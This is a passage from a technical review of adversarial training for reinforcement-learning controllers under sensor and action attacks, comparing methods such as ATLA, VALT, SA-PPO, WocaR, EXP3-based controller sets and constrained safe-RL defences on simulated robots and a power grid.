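In the simple version, one network outputs v and w side by side. Erdem and Üre found that this attacker concentrated on the readings, so the controller's training was uneven. Their balanced version has two output branches. The first outputs the false reading, and the second takes that output as an input and produces the change to the action. This order matters because the controller's action already depends on the false reading, and a change to the action can add to the resulting error or cancel it. The attacker's reward doesn't require an even split, so the balance has to come from the network's structure and from averaging the two branches' contributions during learning.

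Controllers trained against one kind of attack resisted the other poorly. On FingerSpin, where a simulated finger spins an object, the balanced attacker reduced the score of a controller trained only against sensor attacks to 12, and that of one trained only against action attacks to 17. A controller trained against the balanced attacker scored 798, but the comparison favours it because it was tested against the type of attacker it had trained against.

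A fairer test is to run both mixed-trained controllers against attackers that alter only readings or only actions. The balanced version scored 3% to 7% higher than the simple one on two of the three tasks. On the third, swinging up a pendulum, the two tied under action attacks, but under sensor attacks the balanced version averaged 932 and the simple one 679. The simple version's scores had a standard deviation of 401, so it probably failed completely in some runs. Without an attack, however, the balanced version did worse on FingerSpin, scoring 886 compared with 961 for the simple version.

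These results have limited implications for sensor attacks because the attack in the formula for ŝ multiplies the reading, so it cannot change a component whose true value is zero. In the one-variable system with a = 0.8 and k = 0.8, an attack with β = 0.25 still lets the drone reach its goal, since each step cuts the remaining distance to at most a fifth. An attacker who can instead add an error of up to ε to the reading can keep the drone 0.8ε from its goal indefinitely. A spoofed GPS offset is an added error, so a controller trained only on multiplied readings would not have been trained against it.

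### Training the attacker without extra runs

ATLA needs separate runs for the controller and the attacker, which roughly doubles the amount of simulation. It also uses on-policy learning, in which an algorithm learns only from fresh runs of the current controller. Off-policy algorithms need far fewer runs because they store and reuse past steps. But a learned attacker cannot easily use old data, because the controller has changed since the data was collected.

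Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, avoid training the attacker by reinforcement learning at all. Since the attacker's reward is the exact negative of the controller's, its expected future reward is also the negative of what the controller can expect under attack. A single critic can therefore serve both. One update goes roughly as follows:

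1. The program picks a stored step with its true state, action, reward and next true state s′.
2. It uses the critic to find false readings of s′ that would lead the controller to a poor action.
3. It moves the critic's estimate for the stored step towards the reward plus the discounted value of acting on such a false reading in s′.
4. It adjusts the controller to choose actions that the critic rates more highly when the readings are false.

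Step 3 makes the critic estimate the return under an attack that continues. The critics behind MC and MR instead estimate what happens if the attack stops after the current step, so they may miss attacks that only work when sustained.

The attacker in this method does not always choose the worst reading. In one version, VALT-SOFT, it chooses ŝ with a probability proportional to

exp(−V(s,ŝ)/τ)

where V(s,ŝ) is essentially the critic's value for acting on the reading ŝ in the true state s. If two readings have values of 100 and 90, the worse one is 2.7 times as likely at τ = 10 and about 22,000 times as likely at τ = 1. The other version, VALT-EPS, mixes the worst reading that a gradient search can find with random readings. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that this softening makes training more stable than a contest between two extremes.

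They tested the method with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common off-policy algorithm. The table gives the lowest average return across the attacks they tried, with millions of training steps in brackets.

| Controller | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA, on-policy | 3,504 (10) | 1,806 (10) | 2,359 (10) | 2,408 (20) |
| SAC, no defence | −51 (1) | 2,979 (0.5) | 337 (1.5) | −1,953 (3) |
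| SAC with smoothness penalty | 2,026 (1) | 2,947 (0.5) | 5,180 (1.5) | 68 (3) |
| SAC with a separately trained attacker | 1,823 (6) | 3,198 (5.5) | 1,343 (6.5) | −354 (13) |
| VALT-EPS | 4,647 (1) | 3,212 (0.5) | 3,442 (1.5) | 1,487 (3) |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 (1) | 2,986 (0.5) | 4,981 (1.5) | 2,757 (3) |

The two versions needed between a twentieth and a seventh of ATLA's simulation steps. The evidence on robustness is less consistent. On Hopper, SAC without any defence already beat ATLA by a wide margin, so most of the improvement there comes from the underlying algorithm. On Walker2d, the smoothness penalty alone did best. The gains were clearest on HalfCheetah and Ant, but on HalfCheetah VALT-EPS earned only 6,027 without an attack, compared with 10,985 for undefended SAC.

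Reusing old data is also still difficult, because stored steps reflect how earlier controllers behaved under earlier attacks. On Ant, training VALT-SOFT entirely on attacked runs made the controller so pessimistic that learning broke down, and an even mix of attacked and normal runs generally worked better. The method also addresses only attacks on reward. An attacker that aims to cause safety violations is not trying to minimize the controller's reward, so the shared critic would not estimate that attacker's objective. A defender would need a second critic that estimates safety cost under a continuing attack.

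## Weighting the objectives, and training a set of controllers

Whichever attacker supplies the false readings, a learning algorithm needs a single number to improve. To get a controller that performs well both with and without an attack, the designer has to combine the two goals, usually in a weighted sum:

objective = natural return + κ · (robustness term)

The weight κ sets how much natural return the controller may give up during training for a gain in the robustness term. There are two versions, from 2020 and 2022. One penalises changes in action, and the other adds a critic for the worst case. Both now serve mainly as baselines for newer methods.

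### A penalty on changes of action

Zhang and colleagues derived their smoothness penalty from the bound that relates the loss under attack to the largest change in action probabilities. They added it to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common on-policy algorithm, and called the result SA-PPO.

A PPO controller for a robot draws its action from a normal distribution. The network computes the mean μ(s) from the reading, while the covariance matrix C, which describes the random spread around the mean, is the same for every reading. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such distributions then depends only on how far apart their means are, relative to the spread. The penalty takes the worst permitted reading for each state visited in training and adds up the results:

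penalty = ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

Training minimises PPO's usual loss plus κ times this penalty. If a single motor's command has a standard deviation of 0.5, a false reading that shifts the mean command by 0.2 adds ½·(0.2/0.5)² = 0.08 to the penalty, compared with 2 if the standard deviation is 0.1. A constant κ therefore penalises the same shift more heavily if the spread shrinks as the controller learns.

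The gradient search for the worst reading needs noise because the difference between the two means is smallest at the true reading, ŝ = s. The gradient is zero there, so ordinary gradient ascent starting from that point would never move. The other version, which minimises an upper bound on the penalty, takes only a constant factor more computation than running the network once.

The largest gain came on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot whose readings have 376 components. The gradient-search version earned 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest attack tried, while the standard controller earned 5,271 and 884. Here the penalty improved both objectives.

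### A second critic for the worst case

A smooth controller can still follow a fragile strategy. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun et al., 2022) gives the example of a robot whose route home passes close to a bomb, where even a small change of action can be disastrous.

Their method, WocaR, estimates the worst-case return directly. Let A(s) be the set of actions that the controller could take if it received some false reading in B(s). Alongside the ordinary critic, WocaR trains a second critic Q_w to satisfy

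Q_w(s,a) = E[R(s,a) + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_w(s′,a′)]

Like the shared critic of Nakanishi and colleagues, Q_w is trained on recorded steps under the assumption that the attack continues, but WocaR searches over actions instead of false readings. For each next state s′, it bounds the network's output over all permitted readings to get a range of possible actions, then finds the action in that range with the lowest Q_w value. This needs neither a trained attacker nor extra simulation. The range is usually wider than the true set A(s′), so an exact calculation would err towards pessimism, but a learned critic's estimates can be too high or too low.

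PPO makes an action more likely if its advantage Â is positive, that is, if it did better than the controller's average in that state. WocaR replaces the advantage with

Â(s,a) + κ_w · Q_w(s,a)

Suppose one action has an advantage of 1 and a worst-case value of 0.2, and another has 0.7 and 0.8. At κ_w = 0.5 both score 1.1, so the first action scores higher at lower weights and the second scores higher at higher weights. WocaR also keeps a smoothness penalty with its own weight, but makes it stricter in states where a bad action would do more harm. In the game Pong, for example, the paddle's movement matters most when the ball is close.

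Liang and colleagues trained controllers for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah with 40 values of κ_w between 0 and 1. On all three robots, a higher κ_w raised the worst-case return and lowered the natural return. With κ_w close to 0, the controllers resembled ordinarily trained ones, with a high natural return and a very low return under attack. For their main results, they raised κ_w gradually from 0 to 0.8 on these robots and to 0.5 on Ant.

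The table gives the return without an attack, then the lowest average return under five kinds of attack. PA-ATLA is a version of alternating training with a stronger learned attacker, PA-AD, which picks a direction to push the controller's action and then searches for a sensor reading that pushes it that way. RADIAL is another method that penalises vulnerability using limits on the network's output.

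| Controller | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,167 / 160 | 4,472 / 804 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
| RADIAL | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 5,076 / 1,544 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
| WocaR | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

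WocaR had the highest worst-case return on every robot, and on Hopper it needed 2 million training steps, compared with 5 million for PA-ATLA. Liang and colleagues also write that WocaR can always find controllers that dominate the other robust ones. At the weights they chose, this is true only on Ant, because on each of the other robots at least one other robust controller has a higher natural return.

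### The limits of a weight

A weight is meaningful only relative to the units of the terms it combines. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, a penalty on changes of action counts for only a tenth as much as before. Zhang and colleagues also added their penalty to deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm, and searched for the penalty's weight κ between 0.1 and 3 on two small tasks but between 30 and 1,000 on the others. WocaR has the same problem because its worst-case critic learns from rescaled rewards, so a weight of 0.8 does not mean that the worst case counts 80% as much as normal performance.

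Raising the weight doesn't always buy more robustness either. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, report a sweep with figures, using a different robustness term. Their method considers which true states could lie behind a reading. It gives more weight to states in which that reading would be close to the most disruptive one available to an attacker. The robustness term is the error

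δ(ŝ) = R(ŝ,a) − R(b,a) + γ·E[δ(ŝ′)]

where R(ŝ,a) is the reward if the reading ŝ were true and R(b,a) is the average reward over the possible true states. Training subtracts λ·δ from the advantage. On HalfCheetah, they obtained these average returns:

| Weight λ | No attack | Under MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,620 | 4,897 |
| 0.2 | 5,538 | 4,986 |
| 0.3 | 4,994 | 4,731 |
| 0.5 | 4,286 | 4,021 |

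Raising the weight λ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the natural return by 82 points and raises the return under attack by 89. Above 0.2 both returns fall, and the controller trained with λ = 0.5 does worse than the one trained with λ = 0.1, both with and without an attack. Belaire and colleagues conclude that small changes in the weight matter little. Their results between 0.19 and 0.21 fit this, but an increase to 0.3 lowers the natural return by a tenth. MAD is a weak attack, so a higher weight might work better against a stronger one.

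One possible reason is that emphasizing the worst case heavily makes learning harder. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that training on the worst case alone gave a natural return 32% lower than standard training on Hopper and 72% lower on HalfCheetah. They argue that strong attackers create many points where training gets stuck on a robust but poor controller.

Some compromises cannot be reached with any choice of weights. In the one-variable system with a = 0.8, no weighting of speed and lasting error produced the gain of 0.4. The weights also fix the compromise before training, so a designer whose priorities change must retrain the controller.

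### Searching for the Pareto front

A designer can instead look for many compromises first and choose among them afterwards. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe, 2019) does this for a Furuta pendulum, which balances a rod upright on a rotating arm. The controller consists of only four numbers. It multiplies the estimated angles and speeds of the arm and rod by these numbers and adds the results to set the motor voltage.

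They measured performance by average reward, which falls as the machine strays from its target position and as it uses more voltage. For robustness, they tried two measures from control engineering. The lower gain margin is the smallest factor that can multiply the controller's commands without making the machine unstable. The delay margin is the longest delay in the sensor readings that the machine can tolerate.

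Neither measurement needs a mathematical model of the machine. To test a delay, Turchetta and colleagues start the pendulum near its upright position and run it for five seconds with delayed readings. The controller passes if it keeps the arm within 8 degrees and the rod within 4 degrees of the target during the last second in each of five runs. Since a longer delay brings a stable system closer to instability, they can find the longest delay the controller tolerates by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.

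Bayesian optimisation keeps the number of tests low:

1. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict the performance and robustness of untested controllers, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.
2. The program picks the controller that it expects to enlarge the known Pareto front most.
3. It measures that controller's performance and robustness and updates the model.

It measures the size of a front by the area of outcomes that the controllers on it dominate. Suppose one controller scores 0.2 for performance and 0.9 for robustness, and another scores 0.9 and 0.2. Together they dominate an area of 0.32 above the worst corner (0, 0). A third controller that scores 0.5 on both raises the area to 0.41, so the search counts it as an improvement, even though no weighted sum of the scores would rank it first. The area also depends on the units of each objective, so Turchetta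 and colleagues had to rescale performance to keep one objective from having too much influence on the search.

They trained five controllers per method in simulation and ran each five times on the real pendulum. The table shows how often the rod tipped by more than 20 degrees.

| Search objective | No added disturbance | Random sensor errors | 2 g added to the rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 80% | 80% | 100% |
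| Performance and delay margin | 32% | 20% | 84% |
| Performance and gain margin | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The controllers tuned only for performance failed just as often without the added sensor errors as with them. So their main problem was the difference between the simulator and the real machine, and the experiment provides little evidence about resistance to false readings. The errors were also random and no larger than four steps of the angle sensor, or about 0.7 degrees.

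Turchetta and colleagues also trained two controllers directly on the pendulum, one for both performance and gain margin and one for performance alone. With 9 grams added to the rod, the performance-only controller failed every time and the other never failed. But with 5 grams added and noise in both the motor and the sensors, neither failed, and the performance-only controller earned the higher reward.

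A controller can have a good gain margin and still be highly exposed to attack. In the one-variable system with a = 1.2, raising the gain k from 1.2 to 2 improves the lower gain margin from 0.17 to 0.1, since stability requires only that the multiplied gain stay above 0.2. But it also increases the lasting error under a sensor attack from 1.2ε to 10ε. A defender would have to replace the margin with the return under an attack, which takes more computation to measure. The method also suits controllers with a few parameters much better than neural networks with thousands.

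### Training controllers that complement each other

In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) built a set of neural-network controllers to withstand sensor attacks. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied safety costs.) They treated the return under each possible attacker, including no attack, as a separate objective. A controller is redundant if choosing randomly among the others, with fixed probabilities, would do at least as well against every attacker.

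To extend the set, they look for the controller π that solves

max over π of min over ω of max over ν of [J(π,ν) − Σ ω(π′)·J(π′,ν)]

where J(π,ν) is the return of π under the attacker ν, the sum runs over the existing controllers π′, and ω(π′) is the probability of picking each of them. If the result is positive, then however one mixes the existing controllers, the new one does better against some attacker.

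The practical algorithm approximates this search:

1. It tests the existing controllers under the current training attacker and finds the best one.
2. It adjusts the attacker to increase the new controller's lead over that best one.
3. It trains the new controller with PPO under the adjusted attacker.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, it adds the new controller to the set and starts on another.

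This attacker searches for conditions that the existing controllers handle badly and the new one can handle well, rather than for the lowest return, so it might choose a weak attack.

### Choosing among them during deployment

In deployment, a bandit algorithm called EXP3 picks a controller before each run. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, who sees only the payout of the machine just played. EXP3 starts with equal probabilities. After run t, it gives each controller a new probability proportional to

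exp(η · Σ R̂ᵢ(π)), summed over runs i = 1 to t

where η sets how fast the probabilities change. If controller π was in use during run i, then R̂ᵢ(π) is the return of that run divided by the probability with which the algorithm had picked π. Otherwise it is zero. The division makes up for controllers that rarely get a turn: one with a 20% chance is credited with five times its return when it runs.

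The guarantee concerns regret, the return lost compared with using the best single controller in the set throughout. With K controllers, T runs of H steps each and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret per run is at most

2H · √(K · ln K / T)

This limit holds for any sequence of attackers. For five controllers and 800 runs it is 0.2H, a fifth of the highest possible return. Reducing it to 0.05H would take about 12,900 runs, and after ten runs it is higher than any possible loss. The limit compares EXP3 only with keeping one controller throughout, so it does not guarantee that the algorithm will follow an attacker who switches back and forth.

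A controller outside the set might do better than any in it. Liu and colleagues prove that a finite set can bring this possible gain below any chosen threshold, but the proof assumes that each search finds the true optimum, which training a neural network can't ensure. The set may also have to be huge. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than 2ᴴ controllers falls short by at least a quarter of one step's reward against some attacker. For H = 10, avoiding this shortfall takes at least 1,024 controllers, although a quarter of a step's reward is only 2.5% of the highest possible return.

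Five controllers were enough for good results on the simulated robots. The table compares WocaR, listed first, with a set of five controllers. The learned attacker is the kind used in ATLA.

| Robot | No attack | Random errors | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 / 3,652 | 3,633 / 3,653 | 2,390 / 2,526 | 2,579 / 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 / 6,319 | 4,244 / 6,309 | 3,770 / 6,085 | 2,722 / 5,803 |
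| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 7,095 | 5,969 / 6,297 | 5,365 / 5,089 | 4,269 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 5,769 | 5,558 / 5,630 | 3,822 / 4,524 | 3,164 / 4,312 |

The set did better in all but one comparison, though the gains varied greatly. On Hopper, the differences are small relative to the variation between runs. On Walker2d, the set's natural return was also far above the 4,472 that Liang and colleagues report for a standard controller, so something other than robustness probably contributed to the gain. Longer training may partly explain it, since each new controller starts from a copy of the previous one.

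Liu and colleagues also ran EXP3 on a set of three existing controllers, trained with ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR. The new training procedure helped much more on Walker2d than on HalfCheetah. Under PA-AD, the existing set earned 3,158 on Walker2d, compared with 5,803 for the new set, and 4,328 on HalfCheetah, compared with 4,411.

The figures for all methods are medians over repeated training, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of their method is reliability. Under PA-AD, WocaR's best training run scored higher than the best set on Hopper, 3,284 to 3,057, and slightly higher on HalfCheetah. An appendix lists a median of 4,239 for the set on Walker2d, but the main results give 5,803. The lower number is probably a copying error, because the appendix also lists it, with the same standard deviation, as WocaR's best result.

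To test changing attacks, they switched PA-AD on and off on Ant, either at regular intervals or at random. The set kept a higher average return than PA-ATLA and WocaR in every test, and the probabilities shifted visibly when the attack started or stopped. But the set also did better than both on Ant under each condition separately, so the higher average alone does not show how much switching between controllers contributed.

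### The price of adapting

Liu and colleagues say training takes about twice as long as with PA-ATLA or WocaR. They train the first controller in full and each later one for half as many steps, so training five controllers takes three times as many steps as training the first alone.

The need for feedback is a bigger obstacle. EXP3 learns only from complete runs, and in the experiments it took up to 800 runs to settle on the best controller. Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car cannot adapt after a catastrophe. EXP3 also needs the true return of each run. If a drone's reward depends on its distance from the goal and an attacker is falsifying its position readings, the drone can't compute the reward from them. It would need a separate measurement that the attacker can't alter, and a designer who had one might prefer to give it to the controller directly.

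Belaire and colleagues tested how much of the benefit depends on adaptation. Without adaptation, the program picks one of the controllers at random. The table gives the return without an attack and under PA-AD.

| Controller | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR | 3,136 / 2,387 | 4,594 / 3,895 | 5,220 / 4,148 | 5,421 / 2,779 |
| Set, no adaptation | 3,573 / 2,210 | 5,019 / 4,480 | 4,777 / 2,331 | 4,620 / 3,103 |
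| Set, 10 runs of adaptation | 3,691 / 3,221 | 6,001 / 5,520 | 5,722 / 4,522 | 4,747 / 4,186 |
| Belaire and colleagues' method | 3,766 / 2,580 | 5,341 / 4,931 | 5,538 / 4,478 | 5,580 / 3,205 |

Without adaptation, the set did not clearly improve on a single WocaR controller, and it did much worse under attack on HalfCheetah. After adapting for ten runs, it outperformed WocaR under PA-AD on all four robots, far sooner than the theory guarantees. This makes the approach more plausible for a machine that repeats a short task and can survive a few failures.

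The method of Belaire and colleagues combines its objectives with a fixed weight of 0.2 and needs no feedback during deployment. It outperformed their WocaR controllers in every column of the table, though they were testing their own method. Under PA-AD, it performed almost as well as the adapted set on HalfCheetah but much worse on the other three robots.

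## Setting limits and priorities among objectives

A designer who uses a weighted sum decides how much a safety violation counts against reward, but finds out only after training how many violations the controller causes. If a car may spend at most five steps per run above the speed limit, it is more natural to state that number and let training find the weight. The problem then becomes

max over π of J_r(π,ν) subject to J_c(π,ν) ≤ κ, for every permitted attacker ν

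where J_r and J_c are the expected return and the expected total safety cost of the controller π when ν falsifies its readings, and κ is the limit. Nobody can train against every attacker. Liu and colleagues, the group that devised the maximum-cost (MC) and maximum-reward (MR) attackers, therefore pick one of the two and measure both quantities under it. The controller learns to earn as much as it can under an attack on safety, so its worst-case return may be lower.

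### Turning the limit into a moving weight

Learning algorithms still need a single number to improve. The usual way to get one is the Lagrangian, which subtracts the excess cost with a weight λ ≥ 0, called the multiplier:

J_r(π,ν) − λ·(J_c(π,ν) − κ)

Suppose an opponent picks λ to make this number as small as possible. If the controller stays within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, and the number equals the return. If the controller exceeds the limit, the opponent can make the number as low as they like by raising λ. The controller with the highest number against this opponent therefore has the highest return of those within the limit.

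In the simplest version, training alternates between improving the controller at the current λ and updating the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + step · (J_c − κ))

With κ = 5 and a step of 0.01, an average cost of 20 raises λ by 0.15, and an average cost of 3 lowers it by 0.02. The algorithm improves a weighted sum at each step, but the weight λ keeps rising as long as the average cost exceeds κ.

The derivation chooses the controller first and λ second, whereas training optimizes the controller for a given λ. The two orders give the same result only if a condition called strong duality holds, which it doesn't in the one-variable drone example. With a = 0.8 and a limit of 0.67ε on the lasting error, the best gain is k = 0.4, but at any fixed λ the best gain is either 0.8 or 0. If training always found the best controller for the current λ, it would alternate between these two gains. The error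 at k = 0.8 is too large, so λ would rise until k = 0 became preferable, and then fall again. The error averaged over time would meet the limit, but the gain would never settle at 0.4.

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) also reports that strong duality breaks down when safety has to hold against an adversary, though its adversary disturbs the machine's motion rather than its sensors. Liu and colleagues reduce swings by computing λ from the current excess cost, its accumulated total and its rate of change. This helps in practice but doesn't restore the missing guarantee, so a designer has to measure the finished controller's cost.

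### Training under a growing attack

Liu and colleagues built their method on PPO. One round goes as follows:

1. The controller flies or drives a batch of runs while the attacker falsifies its readings.
2. PPO adjusts the controller on these runs, using the weighted sum of return and cost at the current λ.
3. The program updates one critic for reward and one for cost, using the true states. PPO itself doesn't need these critics, but the attacker does.
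4. The attacker switches to the updated critics. To find a false reading, it follows the critic's gradient for up to 200 small steps and stays within the budget.
5. The program raises the attack budget ε by a fixed amount until it reaches its final value.

The budget grows gradually because a strong attacker at the start can keep the controller from exploring, which makes it too cautious to learn the task. Training took from four hours for the simplest task to seven days for the hardest.

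They reused the Run and Circle tasks for the car, drone and Ant from their tests of the attackers, with the same cost limit of 5 per run. They trained each controller with five random seeds and tested each result in 50 runs per attacker, with the same budget as in training.

The table gives the return without an attack, followed by the higher of the two average costs under MC and MR. The smoothness penalty comes from SA-PPO and is added to the same constrained algorithm.

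| Task | Undefended | Smoothness penalty | Trained against MC | Trained against MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 184 | 534 / 14 | 506 / 0.02 | 498 / 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 79 | 339 / 52 | 263 / 13 | 226 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 121 | 700 / 123 | 615 / 5.3 | 596 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 89 | 436 / 126 | 270 / 9.0 | 275 / 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 24 | 600 / 73 | 310 / 11 | 358 / 6.8 |
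| Ant-Circle | 187 / 81 | 198 / 82 | 122 / 9.0 | 123 / 5.7 |

Adversarial training removed most of the violations on every task. On Car-Run, training against MC cut the cost under MC from 184 to 0, while the return without an attack fell by a tenth. On Car-Circle, it cut the cost under MC from 39 to 1.4, but the return fell from 447 to 270. The circle tasks generally lost more return, probably because the most rewarding path lies outside the safe region. A robot that keeps a margin from the boundary loses much of its reward there, whereas the car on a straight track only has to drive a little more slowly.

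The returns show this margin. The MC-trained car earned 506 on Car-Run without an attack and 553 under MC. The attack made it drive faster, but it had been driving slowly enough to stay below the speed limit.

How much natural return is lost depends partly on the underlying algorithm. When Liu and colleagues repeated the Car-Circle experiment with FOCOPS, another algorithm for constrained problems, training against MR barely changed the natural return (306, compared with 304 for the undefended controller) and reduced the cost under MR from 49 to 0.8. However, the undefended FOCOPS controller already earned much less reward than the undefended PPO controller, so there was less return to lose.

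### Which limits the controllers kept

The MC-trained controllers kept their average cost below the limit of 5 on all six tasks under the MC attack, but exceeded it on five tasks under the MR attack. The MR-trained controllers did better overall, though they exceeded the limit on three tasks under one of the two attacks.

Liu and colleagues prove that if a controller stays within the cost limit under an ideal MC attacker, one that causes the highest possible cost over the whole run, it is safe against every attacker with the same budget. The practical MC attacker relies on a learned critic that estimates the cost if the attack stops after the current step, so staying within the limit under it is much weaker evidence of safety. On Drone-Circle, even MAD, which only seeks the largest change in action, raised the cost to 7.6 for the MC-trained controller and 12 for the MR-trained one.

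The smoothness penalty was a poor substitute. It helped on Car-Run and Drone-Run but raised the highest cost on Car-Circle and Drone-Circle. Liu and colleagues also applied the penalty to readings chosen by MC or MR instead of MAD. On several tasks the robots then hardly learned to move, which is why they had no violations. Liu and colleagues explain that MR selects readings that lead to rewarding actions, and the penalty then trains the controller to respond to those readings with the less rewarding action it would have taken without the attack.

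*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports conflicting results from a later experiment, in which the smoothness penalty reduced the harm from attacks, while adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. The attacker learns from demonstrations and has no access to the controller's internals. Training against a critic-guided attacker may never expose a controller to such attacks, which could explain part of the disagreement.

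### A bound on the cost under attack

Liu and colleagues also derive a limit that holds for any attacker. It applies to a controller whose expected cost is at most κ without an attack and whose action probabilities change by at most L per unit of change in the reading. (The measure of change is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.) Under attack, the expected cost is then at most

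κ + 2LεC_m · (1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)²) · (p + γ/(1−γ))

where C_m is the largest cost of a single step and p is the highest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state in one step.

With γ = 0.99, L = 1, ε = 0.05, C_m = 1 and p = 0, the three factors are 0.1, 2,080 and 99, so the bound allows a cost of about 20,600 above κ. But the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 even if every step is a violation, so the bound places no useful limit on this controller's cost. The bound is so loose because its derivation assumes that a changed action could lead to a violation at every later step.

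The excess falls below 100 only if Lε is below about 0.0025, which means that no permitted false reading can change the action probabilities by more than a quarter of a per cent. Keeping the excess to 5 would require an Lε of about 0.00023. A controller that has to use sensor readings to correct its course will rarely be so insensitive to them.

The form of the bound still supports training for smoothness, provided the smooth controller is safe without an attack. L and ε appear only as a product, so a controller that is half as sensitive has the same bound at twice the attack budget. As the product approaches zero, the bound approaches κ.

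Liu and colleagues also interpret the term p as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. The bound gives little support for this advice, though the advice may still be good, because at γ = 0.99, raising p from 0 to its maximum of 1 changes the last factor only from 99 to 100.

### Attacks that build up over time

Because MC looks only one step ahead, controllers trained against it may be vulnerable to attacks that develop over many steps. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an attacker that tries to lower reward and raise cost together. The attacker can change its false reading only gradually from one step to the next, though the permitted change grows during the run.

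*TCRL* proposes a defence of the same name that limits a worst-case cost. It estimates this cost with a critic like WocaR's, but looks for the possible next action with the highest cost instead of the lowest return. The training formula printed in *TCRL* takes the lowest cost, which contradicts the paper's own definition. The defence also requires that, under attack, successive rewards are not strongly correlated and their spread does not change abruptly. These two limits are meant to keep an attacker from predicting the rewards.

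The table shows the average cost under MC, followed by the cost under the gradual attack. Xu and colleagues trained each controller with ten seeds.

| Task | Trained against MC | TCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.6 / 25.3 | 15.6 / 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 4.6 / 29.3 | 6.6 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 / 2.8 | 7.6 / 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 0.2 |

The gradual attack greatly increased the cost of the MC-trained controllers on both ball tasks but made little difference on the car tasks. On every task, TCRL had a lower cost than MC training under the gradual attack but a higher cost under the MC attack, so neither kind of training protects against both attacks.

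TCRL's low costs under the gradual attack are weaker evidence than they appear. The attacker was supposed to reduce the reward, but on Car-Run the controller's reward rose from 760 without an attack to 900 under the attack, with a cost of only 0.18. The reward also rose on the other three tasks. The attack may have failed against these controllers. If so, a more effective attack could still raise their costs.

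An ablation suggests that the worst-case critic provides most of the protection. Removing it raised the cost under the gradual attack from 1.6 to 27.6 on Ball-Run and from 0.2 to 20.5 on Car-Run. Without the two limits on rewards, the controllers received less reward, but on Ball-Circle and Car-Run they had no violations.

*Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) combines a safety limit with an attacker that has memory. Its method, RADAR, trains both the controller and the attacker with PPO, updates the attacker twice for each controller update, and adjusts the multiplier as above. The test systems are a lane-keeping car and an electricity grid with 14 connection points. Only the grid experiment involves a sensor attack; in the car experiment, the attacker alters the steering command.

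The grid controller sets the voltage of six generators, and the attacker can shift each voltage reading by up to 5% of the nominal value. Each connection point whose voltage is outside 94% to 106% of nominal adds 1 to the cost at each step. Over five seeds, violations occurred at 5.6% of steps under attack with RADAR, compared with 6.9% for a version of constrained adversarial training whose attacker treats each step separately and 28.3% for training with a memory-equipped attacker but no safety limit. If these figures are right, the safety limit reduced violations far more than the attacker's memory did.

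However, the reported returns of around 186 are impossible under the stated reward, which is the negative of a squared voltage deviation and so can never be above zero. The formula for the attacker's reward also adds the controller's reward, although the stated aim requires subtracting it. These contradictions could be errors of description, but until someone resolves them, the results are weak evidence.

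### Limiting the loss of return

A designer can also apply a limit to robustness itself. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, maximise natural return subject to

natural return − worst-case return ≤ η · |current natural return|

where η is the tolerated loss, for example 0.2 for 20%. They point out that adding a robustness penalty with a fixed weight amounts to solving such a problem with a multiplier that never changes. In their version, the multiplier rises when the estimated loss exceeds the tolerance and falls when it doesn't.

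The worst-case return is unknown during training, so Andam and colleagues replace the loss with an upper bound. One version uses a variant of Zhang and colleagues' bound, with the average change in action probabilities in place of the largest. Its constant is just as large, so training on the bound directly would put nearly all the weight on keeping the controller's actions unchanged. They therefore rescale the penalty's gradient to the same length as the return's gradient before multiplying it by λ. They also estimate the largest reward from recent runs and drop a term for the change between successive controllers. These changes make training stable, but η is no longer a guaranteed maximum for the loss.

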